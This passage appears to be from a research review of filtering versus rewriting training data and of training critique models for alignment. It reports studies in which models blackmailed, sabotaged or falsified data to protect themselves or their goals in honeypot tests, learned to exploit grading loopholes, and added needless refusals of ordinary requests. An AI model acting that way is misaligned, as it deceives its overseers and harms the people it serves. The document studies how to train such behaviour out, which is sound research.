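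The two methods also leave different prompts in the dataset. Suppose a developer has 100 prompts, 60 of them routine and 40 as hard as the care-home manager's. The model's first draft is good for 90% of the routine prompts and 20% of the hard ones. A perfect filter keeps 54 routine examples and 8 hard ones, so hard prompts fall from 40% of the data to 13%, even though the model needed those most. If a rewriter repaired half of the bad drafts in each group, the developer would have 81 good examples, 24 of them (30%) for hard prompts.

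Writing more drafts would work about as well in this case. With four independent drafts for each hard prompt, there is a 59% chance that at least one is good, so a perfect filter would also keep about 24 of the 40 hard prompts. But if only 1% of drafts for hard prompts were good, four drafts each would keep only one or two of the 40. Rewriting has a clear advantage when good drafts are rare and the rewriter can still produce a good response.

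A model can write in a revision what it almost never writes in a draft because it has different text in its context when it revises. If that text includes the curt refusal and a page of the constitution about excessive caution, the model is unlikely to refuse the manager again. But the first draft might also have been better if the model had been given that page from the start.

### Anthropic's experiments on blackmail and sabotage

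Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, from misbehaving in honeypot tests. These are fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can protect itself or its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried filtering. They generated scenarios much like the tests, used a judge model to remove every transcript in which the assistant gave in to the temptation, and fine-tuned on the roughly 10,000 that remained. The rate fell only to 15%, even though every example showed an assistant resisting a temptation very similar to those in the tests. Filtering by scores from the reward model used in Claude's ordinary training worked even less well. They think this reward model, like Claude itself at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour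 in such situations.

Two of the published transcripts suggest what the filter missed, since a judge that checks only whether the assistant misbehaved would pass both. In one, an AI that inspects damaged boat propellers could sabotage a rival system. It dwells on the rival's safety record and what the contest means for its own goals, then declines in a couple of sentences. In the other, an AI could falsify performance data that will decide its future. It reasons that this would be deceptive, objects that the comparison is unfair, and plans to raise the problem openly through the proper channels.

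The second transcript came from a drafter whose system prompt also told it to be transparent, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The researchers deleted these extra instructions before training, so the model learned to respond this way without them. They still filtered the transcripts, and the rate fell to about 3%. Filtering worked far better once the drafts included good responses to keep. Cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement.

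The six-step "difficult advice" pipeline, introduced earlier, rewrites the user's message to sound more realistic and later rewrites the response to fit the constitution.

| Training data | Misaligned behaviour in the honeypot tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Honeypot transcripts, filtered | 15% |
| Honeypot transcripts with better drafting instructions, filtered | about 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | about 1% |
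| Difficult advice, all six steps | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the prompt rewrite | 2% |
| Difficult advice without the response rewrite | 19% |

The advice dataset matched the largest honeypot dataset with 1/28 as much text, even though its assistant only advises people and never faces the temptation itself. Skipping the prompt rewrite made no difference beyond the margin of error, but skipping the response rewrite removed nearly all the benefit, with a result of 19%, close to where the model began.

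Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have been the model in training and to have written both the drafts and the rewrites. If so, the improvement didn't come from a stronger model, which makes this some of the best evidence that a model can repair its own alignment data.

However, this isn't a direct comparison of rewriting with filtering. The 15% and the 1% come from different prompts, and Kutasov and colleagues don't report results for filtering the unrewritten advice or for a best-of-N baseline that used the same amount of compute. Their honeypot filter checked only what the assistant did, so a filter that scored the assistant's reasoning might have done better.

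The role of the constitution is also unclear. The drafter saw a part about being safe, while the rewriter saw the section relevant to the conversation. If these were different passages, some of the benefit of rewriting could come from showing the model the right text. The honeypot result makes this a serious possibility, because better drafting instructions and a filter reached 3% without any rewriting. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could merge drafting and rewriting, producing the better version on the first attempt.

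### The same bad examples, deleted or rewritten

A fairer comparison tests deletion and rewriting on the same examples. *Correct, Don't Delete* does this for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The training set combined 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice with the same number of ordinary chats. The paper randomly selected a quarter of the bad examples and either left them unchanged, deleted them, or replaced each with a correct answer to the same question. It then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each version and measured how often the model's coherent answers to 56 general questions were misaligned.

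| Treatment of the bad examples | Bad examples left, as a share of the data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28.5% |
| A quarter deleted | 43% | 26.8% |
| A quarter rewritten | 38% | 19.5% |
| Half deleted | 33% | 26.3% |
| Half rewritten | 25% | 14.1% |

The model evidently learns something from good answers that it doesn't learn from the removal of bad ones. In the table, deleting half of the bad examples left a smaller share of bad data than rewriting a quarter of them, yet the model gave misaligned answers more often. Greater dilution of the remaining bad examples therefore can't fully explain why rewriting works better than filtering.

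Rewording alone didn't lower the rate either. When the rewriter rephrased a tenth of the bad answers but kept their bad advice, the rate was 29.6%, slightly higher than with no change. Correcting those same answers lowered it to 24.8%. Replacing them with the dataset's own correct answers, written by GPT-4o, worked about as well, at 25.1%.

Another control tested whether the correct answers had to be paired with the original prompts. It deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added the same number of new medical questions with correct answers. The rate was 23.1%, between the rates for deletion and rewriting. A second set of training runs gave a similar ordering, and across both sets, adding the new questions provided a little under half of rewriting's advantage over deletion. A developer who has to discard bad responses can therefore recover some of the benefit of rewriting by adding good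 responses to similar prompts.

In two further tests, it made no measurable difference whether good answers were written for the original prompts or for different ones. The first test trained models to exploit loopholes in how a task is graded. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples barely changed the model's score for this behaviour, which stayed at about 63 out of 100. Good-faith answers lowered it by just over 20 points, whether they answered the same prompts or different ones. The second test started from models that already gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time. Brief further training on corrected answers cut this to 2.4%, and correct answers to other medical questions cut it to 2.5%. The same amount of training on ordinary chats cut it only to 14.9%.

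A different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, wrote all the corrections, and it didn't have to find the bad answers because they were already known. The results therefore show the value of good replacements, but not whether the Qwen model could have written them.

Some of the benefit may come from training the model to imitate a careful assistant, even on unrelated subjects, rather than from correct medical facts. One version of the training data left out a quarter of the bad advice and added answers to questions about bicycles, home repairs, pets and the outdoors. The misalignment rate was 26.3% with the original human answers, about the same as after deletion alone, and 21.8% with the rewriter's versions. The difference between the two was clear with only two of the three judge models.

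These experiments were also small, with three training runs per condition and an adapter that changes only a tiny part of the model. Rewriting also beat deletion on a second base model and with bad financial advice. But each correction would have less to fix in a dataset of slightly unhelpful drafts than in one where half the examples are harmful.

The choice of test also matters. Scores on multiple-choice medical exams barely changed under any treatment, but a judge's ratings of the models' written medical answers differed by more than 50 points out of 100. A developer who relied on the exams would have concluded that deleting and rewriting worked equally well.

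### Why removing examples can do so little

The bad medical advice was planted, but filtering also often works poorly on unwanted behaviour that nobody planted. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained a version of the open model OLMo 3 and tried to remove habits such as heavy use of bold type, presenting both sides of every question, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They looked for the training examples most responsible for each habit, removed them and trained again. This had very little effect on most habits, with refusal the main exception.

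*Correct, Don't Delete* reports that, for six of the seven behaviours, removing the most implicated tenth of the data generally did no better than removing a random tenth. It also mentions a hypothesis from that work that fine-tuning may bring out these behaviours rather than teach them. If a model learned from the internet how a soothing assistant talks, a few examples could bring out that manner, and removing most of them wouldn't erase it. A rewritten example would at least show the model a different way to respond.

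Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a similar problem in a version of Gemini that had only been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model had inherited three traits: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. *Correct, Don't Delete* reports preliminary results in which dropping a small set of implicated prompts had almost no effect on two of these traits, but keeping the prompts and using another teacher model's responses removed both. This supports replacing responses, though the replacements were a different model's responses, not revisions of the originals.

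Replacing a response doesn't always work better than removing it. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* studied a harmful behaviour that OLMo 2 developed during direct preference optimisation. The researchers either removed the preference pairs most implicated in the behaviour or swapped their labels, so that the rejected response became the preferred one. *Correct, Don't Delete* notes that swapping reduced the behaviour more than removal did at the largest of three intervention sizes, but not at the two smaller ones. Swapping is a crude correction, because the originally rejected response may not be good either.

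Filtering has a clearer advantage when the developer wants the model not to know something. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pre-training data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This took few resources and greatly reduced the models' medical ability, and it worked better on larger models. Correcting the medical text would still have taught the models medicine. Most alignment data is meant to teach the model something, such as how to give the care-home manager a good answer, so removing bad answers isn't enough.

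### Keeping the prompts a model gets wrong

Fine-tuning a model on something as harmless as school maths can weaken its earlier safety training. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) tried to prevent this by having each model write its own safety examples, which made up a tenth of the new training data. A separate safety model flagged unsafe responses, and the researchers either excluded those examples or replaced the responses.

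For Llama 3, replacing the flagged responses worked much better than excluding those examples. After fine-tuning, 6.28% of its responses to safety tests were harmful with no safety examples in the mix, 4.99% with the flagged examples excluded, and 0.58% with their responses replaced. OLMo 2 started out safer, and its rates were 0.55% with exclusion and 0.50% with replacement. Replacement has little room to improve on exclusion when a model already handles nearly all the prompts well.

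Fang and colleagues call the replacement step "response revision," but the model never saw its first draft. They gave it the user's request again, told it the request was harmful, and asked it to refuse. The model therefore wrote a new response from a better prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that editing a bad draft helps.

The experiment supports keeping the hard prompts. The flagged examples were usually less than 10% of what the model wrote, but Fang and colleagues sampled them to make up half of the safety examples whenever there were enough. Excluding the flagged examples removed all the prompts the model had failed on, while replacing their responses kept those prompts and gave them much more weight. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of better responses from that of the extra weight.

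The improvement may also have come with more needless refusals. One of the failures that Fang and colleagues describe is Llama 3 agreeing to write a vivid murder scene for a crime novel. An instruction to refuse would turn this into an example of rejecting a novelist's ordinary request. The evaluation measured harmful responses and accuracy on the new tasks, but not needless refusals. The same safety model also flagged the training responses and scored the final results, so any systematic errors it makes would affect both.

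### Rewrites in preference pairs

With preference pairs, the alternative to rewriting is to write two drafts and have a judge pick the better one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared these methods in 2024, using the lightly revised pairs described earlier. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. GPT-4-turbo did the revising and the judging. In a control dataset, it wrote the winning response without seeing the draft.

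They also tried several ways of training on the pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can make both responses in a pair less likely. APO-zero, one of their own alternatives, explicitly makes the winning response more likely and the losing one less likely. The table gives the improvement in percentage points at the best of 18 checkpoints, so the figures for every method are somewhat high.

| How the winning response was made | Gain with DPO | Gain with the best training method |
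|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo revised the draft | 0.55 | 7.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two drafts | 4.00 | 4.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo wrote a new response | −5.00 | 2.45 |

The revised pairs gave the largest gain. In the control, GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred responses from scratch and DPO made the model worse, so GPT-4-turbo's ability wasn't enough by itself. Perhaps the model learned from differences between the responses that were unrelated to quality.

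But the advantage of revision depended on the training method. With DPO, the judged pairs did much better. On a later version of the same test, the best results were close, at 5.95 points for revision and 5.35 for judging. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges the responses, the judged pairs scored higher. This is decent evidence that careful revision can make better pairs, but a developer who switched to revised pairs and changed nothing else might have gotten worse results.

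CH-Wang and colleagues dealt with one weakness of that comparison by having the drafter, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewrite its own responses. Human annotators critiqued long answers about reviews, news stories and other documents by highlighting the passages they liked or disliked and giving reasons. The model then revised the disliked passages one at a time. Annotators took only 9% longer to critique two responses this way than to choose the better one.

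The researchers trained models on several kinds of pairs and had people compare the results. They reported Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training data | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 1383 |
| Imitating the final rewrites | 1377 |
| Pairs of drafts ranked by people | 1465 |
| Draft and version with one passage fixed | 1525 |
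| Draft and final rewrite | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1634 |

The ratings imply that the model trained on drafts and final rewrites would beat the one trained on ranked drafts about 70% of the time. This estimate is very uncertain because the ratings are based on only 263 human comparisons among seven models. The criticism also came from humans, and the researchers haven't yet tried having the model highlight its own faults. They found that training on the stepwise pairs with DPO could make a model degenerate badly, which is consistent with DPO's poor results on lightly revised pairs in the 2024 experiment.

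In both studies, rewrites were much more useful as half of a pair than as examples to imitate. Imitating the final rewrites left the Elo rating unchanged. On the original version of MixEval-Hard, imitating GPT-4-turbo's revisions gained 0.65 points, the same as imitating the drafts it had picked. Yet Kutasov and colleagues got their large improvement from supervised fine-tuning on rewrites alone.

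A likely reason is that the rewriters changed responses by different amounts. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues asked for minimal edits to responses that were often already decent, so a model trained to imitate the edited responses had little new to learn. CH-Wang and colleagues had only 277 rewritten responses. Anthropic's rewriter could change the whole response and its reasoning. Developers should probably ask for small edits that fix real faults when making preference pairs, and for the best response the rewriter can write when making examples for imitation.

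### What the rewriter knows about the user

A rewriter may need information that isn't in the conversation. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with AI models and privately note why they sent each message and what they thought of each response. In one example, an inexperienced traveller asks how to prepare for a trip and gets a standard checklist. The traveller privately notes that it is generic and leaves out the conference the trip is for, but mentions neither problem in the next message and only asks for a structured breakdown.

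Jin and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses that had disappointed users. They gave it the user's private thought about the response for one dataset, and only the user's next message for another. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to prefer the rewrites to the originals, then measured how often GPT-4o chose Qwen's responses on a test of following instructions, adjusting for style. The original model scored 22.5%. Training raised this to 43.6% with the message-guided rewrites and 48.1% with the thought-guided ones.

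This doesn't establish that the private thoughts led to better rewrites, because there were 1,000 thought-guided pairs and only 450 message-guided ones. Jin and colleagues kept the difference deliberately because the same conversations reveal more dissatisfaction in people's thoughts than in their messages. The comparison is a fair test of which information is more worth collecting, but not of which helps a rewriter more per response. They also trained on 1,000 message-guided rewrites from an older collection of chats and got 41.5%, so extra pairs don't guarantee a higher score.

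Most of the improvement already appeared with the users' messages. GPT-5.4 is also far stronger than the model being trained, and there was no version in which it rewrote the responses without feedback, so some of the gain could come from learning to write more like GPT-5.4.

A separate part of the study gives better evidence that outside information matters. Jin and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to infer users' reactions to responses, often with access to the user's next message. On a scale from 1 to 5, the guesses averaged 2.5 for similarity to what users had written, between "minimal" and "partial" overlap. A model that criticises the reply to the care-home manager has to make the same kind of guess. It may notice that the reply is cold but miss that the manager is mostly afraid of the residents being separated. Generating more drafts wouldn't solve this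 either, because the judge choosing among them would also be guessing.

### Rewriting first, then filtering

Developers can use both rewriting and filtering. Anthropic trains models on synthetic documents about its constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts, and Kutasov and colleagues publish much of the pipeline. A model drafts each document, a fresh copy of the model reviews and rewrites it, and a final step scores the results and discards those that fit the constitution poorly.

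The rewriter's instructions reduce some of the usual risks. The rewriter must first list the problems it finds, so this pipeline includes a written critique, although one model call produces both the critique and the new version. It may copy the document unchanged if nothing needs fixing, which protects good drafts. It must improve even a badly misaligned document as much as it can, because a later filter removes any that are still unacceptable.

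A filter placed before the rewriter would discard the documents that most need repair, while one placed after it only has to remove those the rewriter couldn't fix. If the same approach is used for responses, some hard prompts may still disappear, as when the rewriter adds sympathy to the care-home refusal but still gives the manager no action to take that night. A developer can find the missing prompts by comparing those that went into the pipeline with those that survived, and can then write new drafts for them or ask a person to answer them.

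## Does training a separate critic help?

On RefineBench, models that barely improved their responses on their own could fix most of the faults they were told about. One way to identify those faults is to train a second model to write critiques. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes written feedback as more informative than a single score, though it takes less work to produce than a complete example response. The critic can start as a copy of the model that writes the drafts, but it is trained separately.

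### Three ways to train a critic

Developers can pay people to write or rate critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reviews code. Contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used its scores to train the critic. Contractors agreed with each other more about critiques when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

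Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. But CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. Critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the response's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" responses without critiques, the figure was 6%. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the critic chose which responses to flag and reading a criticism may make a reviewer harsher. The team didn't train an assistant on the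 corrected data, which would have been expensive, so the experiment doesn't show that the critic led to a better model.

Stronger models can write the critiques instead, but a critic trained on those critiques will learn their mistakes too. To reduce this problem, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, had four models criticise each response. GPT-4 then sorted the criticisms into seven quality categories and merged the sound ones. For a later round of reinforcement learning, the researchers paired better critiques with worse ones and had four small models revise the response using each critique. They kept a pair only if the better critique led to better revisions on average. The resulting 7B critic scored 75.7 on one test of critiquing, close to GPT-4's 78.8.

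The remaining approach rewards a critique for what the rewriter does with it. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, define a critique's utility as

utility = share of the rewrites made from the critique that a judge prefers to the draft

with ties counting as half. For every draft, they generated four critiques and five rewrites per critique, and had a judge compare each rewrite with the draft twice, swapping the order. That makes 64 model calls per draft before any training of the critic.

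One study trained several small critics on dialogue, summaries, question answering, maths and code. With Llama-3-8B as the critic, the rewrites had an average utility of 84.3% after training and 75.8% before it, as judged by GPT-4. When the drafters rewrote their own responses without a critique, the average was 72.6%. An untrained critic was therefore only slightly better than a direct rewrite, and most of the benefit came from training. Dialogue, the task closest to alignment data, showed a similar pattern, with 87.0% for the trained critic, 75.8% for the untrained critic and 75.2% for direct rewriting.

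Yu and colleagues also trained a version of the critic to write critiques that a judge preferred, without considering the resulting rewrites. Its utility was 72.9%, lower than before training. Readers found its critiques thorough, but the suggestions were often vague. However, in a small human evaluation of 40 dialogue responses, people slightly favoured the rewrites made from these critiques, by 17 to 14 with 9 ties. The advantage in dialogue therefore depends on GPT-4's judgement.

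When the untrained critic also judged the rewrites during training, the final critic was about as good as with a stronger judge. This result may be more useful to a developer at the frontier.

### Critics that approve or reject everything

A critic rewarded for better rewrites can still be bad at telling good drafts from bad ones. Suppose 60 of 100 drafts are good. When the critic objects to a draft, the rewriter has a one-in-four chance of repairing it if it is bad, and the same chance of spoiling it if it is good. The table compares two possible rewards for three critics.

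| Critic | One point for each good final response | One point for each repair, 0.2 for each good draft that stays good |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every draft | 60 | 12 |
| Objects to every draft | 55 | 19 |
| Objects only to the bad drafts | 70 | 22 |

The discerning critic scores highest under both rewards. But a critic that can't yet tell the drafts apart scores higher by approving everything under the first reward and by objecting to everything under the second. Rewarding the change in quality has the same effect as the first reward, because it only subtracts the 60 drafts that were already good.

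Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed both habits when they trained critics for school-level maths in *Critique-RL*. Rewarding the critic for correct final answers, or for the change in correctness, made it too conservative, and it encouraged the drafter to leave its answers alone. Adding extra reward for repairs made it too aggressive, and the drafter changed more correct answers. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of draft, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

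Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages:

stage one reward = 1 if the critic's verdict on the draft matches the answer key, otherwise 0

stage two reward = (1 if the rewritten answer is correct, otherwise 0) + β₁ × (stage one reward)

β₁ sets how much the verdict counts. Stage two also has a penalty that discourages the critic from moving far from its stage-one version. The table gives results on the MATH problems, with both the drafter and the critic starting from Qwen2.5-3B.

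| Critic | Correct verdicts on drafts | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9% |
| Trained only to imitate example critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Stage one only | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Stage two only | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| Both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The second training stage, which also rewards correct verdicts, produces most of the improvement on its own. The choice of critic made more difference on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems. The imitation-trained critic lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 46.5%, while the critic trained in both stages raised it to 56.7%.

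Xi and colleagues also tested whether the critic needs to be a separate model. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, training the drafter directly by reinforcement learning gave 49.8% correct answers, and training one model to answer and then correct itself gave 56.5%. Using a separate critic gave 58.4%, only about two points more than self-correction. The separate critic's verdicts were much better, though, and developers can reuse it with other drafters. With the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B as the drafter, 89% of the 7B critic's verdicts were correct, but accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, from 79.1%.

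Yu and colleagues rewarded their Llama-3-8B critic only for its effect on rewrites, yet its accuracy at picking the better of two responses rose from 69.7% to 77.6% on a standard test. This seems to conflict with the account above, but comparing two responses is different from deciding whether one draft needs repair. When a draft can't be improved, their critic can earn at most half a point, however accurately it recognises this.

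A critic can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. For example, it could learn to reject the care-home refusal for being short, and the rewriter would then only make it longer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that critics rewarded only for the right verdict tend to write superficial, templated critiques that miss the main problem. Adding human-written feedback to the training signal made the critiques more precise and varied.

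### HelpSteer3

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so a critic for them needs other training signals. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected critiques and edits from more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries. Three to five people critiqued each response in 2 to 10 sentences, starting with how helpful it was. Other annotators then edited the response to follow the feedback. After filtering, the NVIDIA team had critiques of 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461.

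They excluded responses from editing if most annotators had rated them perfectly helpful, because these had nothing meaningful to improve, or not helpful, because these needed a completely new answer. The care-home refusal might fall into the second group, since its two sentences contain little worth keeping.

The team trained one 70B model to write critiques and another to edit responses. After learning to imitate human edits, the edit model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the feedback clearly identified a problem. The team suspects this happened because the human editors had kept most of the original words, so the model could predict most tokens correctly by copying. They then used reinforcement learning to favour good edits over unchanged copies and edits that ignored the feedback, and the copying stopped.

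The next table gives results with drafts from a third 70B model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron. Arena Hard contains difficult requests, many about code, maths or logic, while AlpacaEval has easier ones.

| Method | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 85.0 | 57.6 | 2,200 |
| Drafter prompted to criticise and edit | 84.6 | 64.6 | 3,587 |
| Trained critic, drafter prompted to edit | 85.4 | 66.2 | 2,321 |
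| Trained critic and edit model | 87.0 | 62.8 | 2,614 |
| Trained critic and edit model, no reinforcement learning | 86.4 | 64.4 | 2,284 |
| Edit model trained without critiques, no reinforcement learning | 84.5 | 67.4 | 2,534 |

The last two rows are the fairest test of a written critique. The critique raised scores by 1.9 points on the difficult requests but lowered scores by 3.0 points on the easy ones, so a direct rewrite may be better for simple prompts. Arena Hard scores have a margin of error of about ±1.5 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Training only the critic also improved Arena Hard scores little, because the prompted drafter carried out the edits poorly.

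Generating more of everything helped further, with a reward model picking the best final response where there were several:

| What increased from 2 to 16 | Arena Hard with 2 | Arena Hard with 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts, without editing | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| Drafts, each criticised and edited | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Useful critiques per draft | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Edits per set of critiques | 88.4 | 89.6 |

Using eight drafts with 16 useful critiques per draft gave a score of 91.0 on Arena Hard. Choosing the final response with a newer model raised the score to 92.7, the best reported result on the benchmark in March 2025.

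Wang and colleagues estimate that the 91.0 score took about as many tokens as best-of-16 selection, which scored 88.5. The comparison isn't matched on compute, because their estimate seems to count the eight drafts and eight edits but not the critiques. Many critiques contained no suggestion, so the team generated 64 per draft to get 16 useful ones, or 512 in total. If these were as long as the human critiques, which averaged 438 characters, they would contain about six times as much text as 16 drafts.

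The team also used the system to generate responses to about 22,000 prompts, then fine-tuned three models on them so that each could write a better response at the first attempt. Llama-3.3-70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard, though much of that gain could come from imitating the stronger Nemotron drafter. Nemotron itself rose from 85.0 to 88.4, which is better evidence that criticism and editing can improve a model's own data. But no model was trained on the best of 16 unedited drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

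In a small human comparison, annotators preferred the full system's response for 16 prompts and the plain draft for 7, and rated the two about the same for 21.

### Does it matter what the critique says?

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, tested whether a critique's content matters or whether a critique helps only by prompting another attempt. In their method, a small model drafts an answer, and a stronger teacher criticises the draft and writes a better answer. The small model then learns to produce the better answer from the prompt, its draft and the critique. After training, it gets only the prompt.

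For about 10,000 problems, the researchers kept the drafts and target answers fixed and changed only the critiques. The table gives accuracy on three sets of maths problems, averaged over three training runs.

| Critique during training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the actual error | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| The same generic text every time | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |
| Taken from an unrelated problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |

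Specific, relevant critiques worked best on all three tests, and irrelevant ones did worse than generic text. So a critique's content matters, but the largest differences come from the smallest tests. AMC23 has only 40 problems and AIME24 has 30, so a five-point difference on AMC23 is two problems. On MATH-500, relevant critiques beat generic ones by 1.5 points.

The target answers were identical, so this experiment shows that critiques can be useful as context during training, not that they lead to better rewrites. Constitutional AI discarded its critiques once the revisions were written. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* notes that other early work did the same, while later methods keep the critique in the training context so the model can learn how criticism leads to correction.

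A model can also learn to write the critiques itself. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in October in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, using four small and medium-sized models as agents. The agents shopped in a simulated online store or served airline or retail customers under a written company policy. The customer service tasks are closer to following a constitution than maths problems are. An expert model reviewed each agent's actions, explained every mistake, and supplied the correct action.

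The researchers kept each mistake in the agent's context, followed by a message that the action was wrong, and trained the agent to write an explanation of the mistake, a corrected action, or both. In all eight combinations of model and task, agents trained only on explanations did better than agents trained only on corrected actions, by 5.0 percentage points on average. Without one model's shopping results, the average advantage is about 3 points. Training on both usually worked best. The agents received no critiques when tested, so learning to explain mistakes evidently helped them avoid mistakes.

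Gemma 4 31B was the expert throughout, and in one condition it also criticised its own actions. Its success rate on customer service then rose from 65.1% to 69.4%. The usual training on corrected actions, with the mistakes removed, reached 66.7%. This looks encouraging for a laboratory with no stronger model, although the expert had information that the agent lacked, including the correct actions and the marking criteria. For the three smaller agents, removing this information lowered success on customer service by 7.5 points on average. Replacing the detailed reviewing instructions with minimal ones mattered much less.

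Learning to write critiques can also make a model worse at answering users. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tested a model trained only to produce critiques, and its accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 76.9% to 55.6%. Zeng and colleagues trained on the agents' correct actions as well as critiques. Keeping the critic separate avoids the problem because only the critic learns to answer in critiques.

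### From maths and code to conduct

The two bad habits that Xi and colleagues found should also appear when critics judge conduct, because they come from the rewards, not from anything specific to maths. If most drafts are already decent, a critic rewarded for good final responses can score well by approving every draft. The remedy is harder to apply to conduct because it needs reliable verdicts on the drafts.

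Xi and colleagues trained a critic for news summaries using a reward model in place of the answer key. The reward model's score for the summaries rose from 19.69 without a critic to 19.94 with an untrained critic and 20.81 with a trained one. The trained critic's own scores also came much closer to the reward model's. But the same reward model provided both the training signal and the final scores, so the critic may have learned what that model scores highly instead of what makes a good summary.

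Other researchers are also cautious about going beyond checkable answers. *RefCritic* (2025) similarly rewards both correct verdicts and better rewrites, but tests the method on maths. *ReCrit* (2026) rewards useful corrections and penalises abandoning a correct answer under criticism. It uses scientific questions with fixed answers and leaves open-ended tasks to future work, partly because they need stronger judges. HelpSteer3 covers open-ended requests, but its developers filtered out potentially unsafe prompts, so it offers little evidence on when to refuse.

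Some recent methods for improving a model's conduct still rely on prompting. In Bell and colleagues' pipeline, a prompted critic lists the changes that a constitutional principle requires, and the reviser may use only that list. *Reflect* (2026) also revises responses according to written principles, then reuses the results as fine-tuning examples and preference pairs.

*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) trains a model to correct harmful responses without a written critique. The model receives a definition of the risk and the response, and returns either a corrected version or, if there is no harm, an empty string, which gives it a clear way to leave a good draft unchanged. This approach suits harms that a developer can define in advance. It is less suited to the care-home refusal, which contains nothing harmful.

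The method in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) is closer to what that case needs. It trains a critic for one particular drafter and rewards a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, the drafter follows it, and the response improves in that respect. The critic therefore gets no credit when the drafter ignores a poor critique and improves the response anyway. The successful rewrites then become preference data for the drafter, and the critic trains again on the improved drafter. But the method still needs a way to judge whether a weakness is real.

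Developers might get reliable verdicts on conduct by adapting CriticGPT's training, in which people inserted bugs into code. A developer could take advice that people had approved and remove one thing from it, such as what the manager can do before the inspector arrives. The developer would then know what a good critique should mention, and could include unaltered responses to teach the critic when to approve. McAleese and colleagues warn that the bugs people insert differ from those models make naturally, and the same would probably be true of faults in advice. A critic trained on missing steps might still miss the fault in a response that includes every step but treats the manager as a suspect.

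## How should a compute budget be divided between drafting, judging and rewriting?

More drafting, judging and rewriting can all add good examples to a dataset, so a developer with a fixed budget needs to know how much compute each good example takes. In the hundred-draft example, suppose a draft takes 1 unit of compute, a judgement 0.5 and a direct rewrite 1.2. These figures are invented, and real ones vary widely.

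This time the model writes one draft for each of 100 prompts. As before, 60 drafts are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Filtering uses 150 units of compute and keeps 54 good drafts and 12 bad ones. The judge rejects the other 34, of which 6 are good and 28 are bad.

The developer could write and judge one new draft for each prompt whose draft was rejected. If every new draft has the same 60% chance of being good, this adds 18 good examples. The developer could instead rewrite the 34 rejected drafts. If the rewriter repairs 70% of the bad ones and spoils 10% of the good ones, 25 of the rewrites are good. The table also includes two variations.

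| Method | Cost | Examples kept | Good examples | Share that are good | Cost per good example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 150 | 66 | 54 | 82% | 2.8 |
| Redraft rejected prompts once and judge again | 201 | 88 | 72 | 82% | 2.8 |
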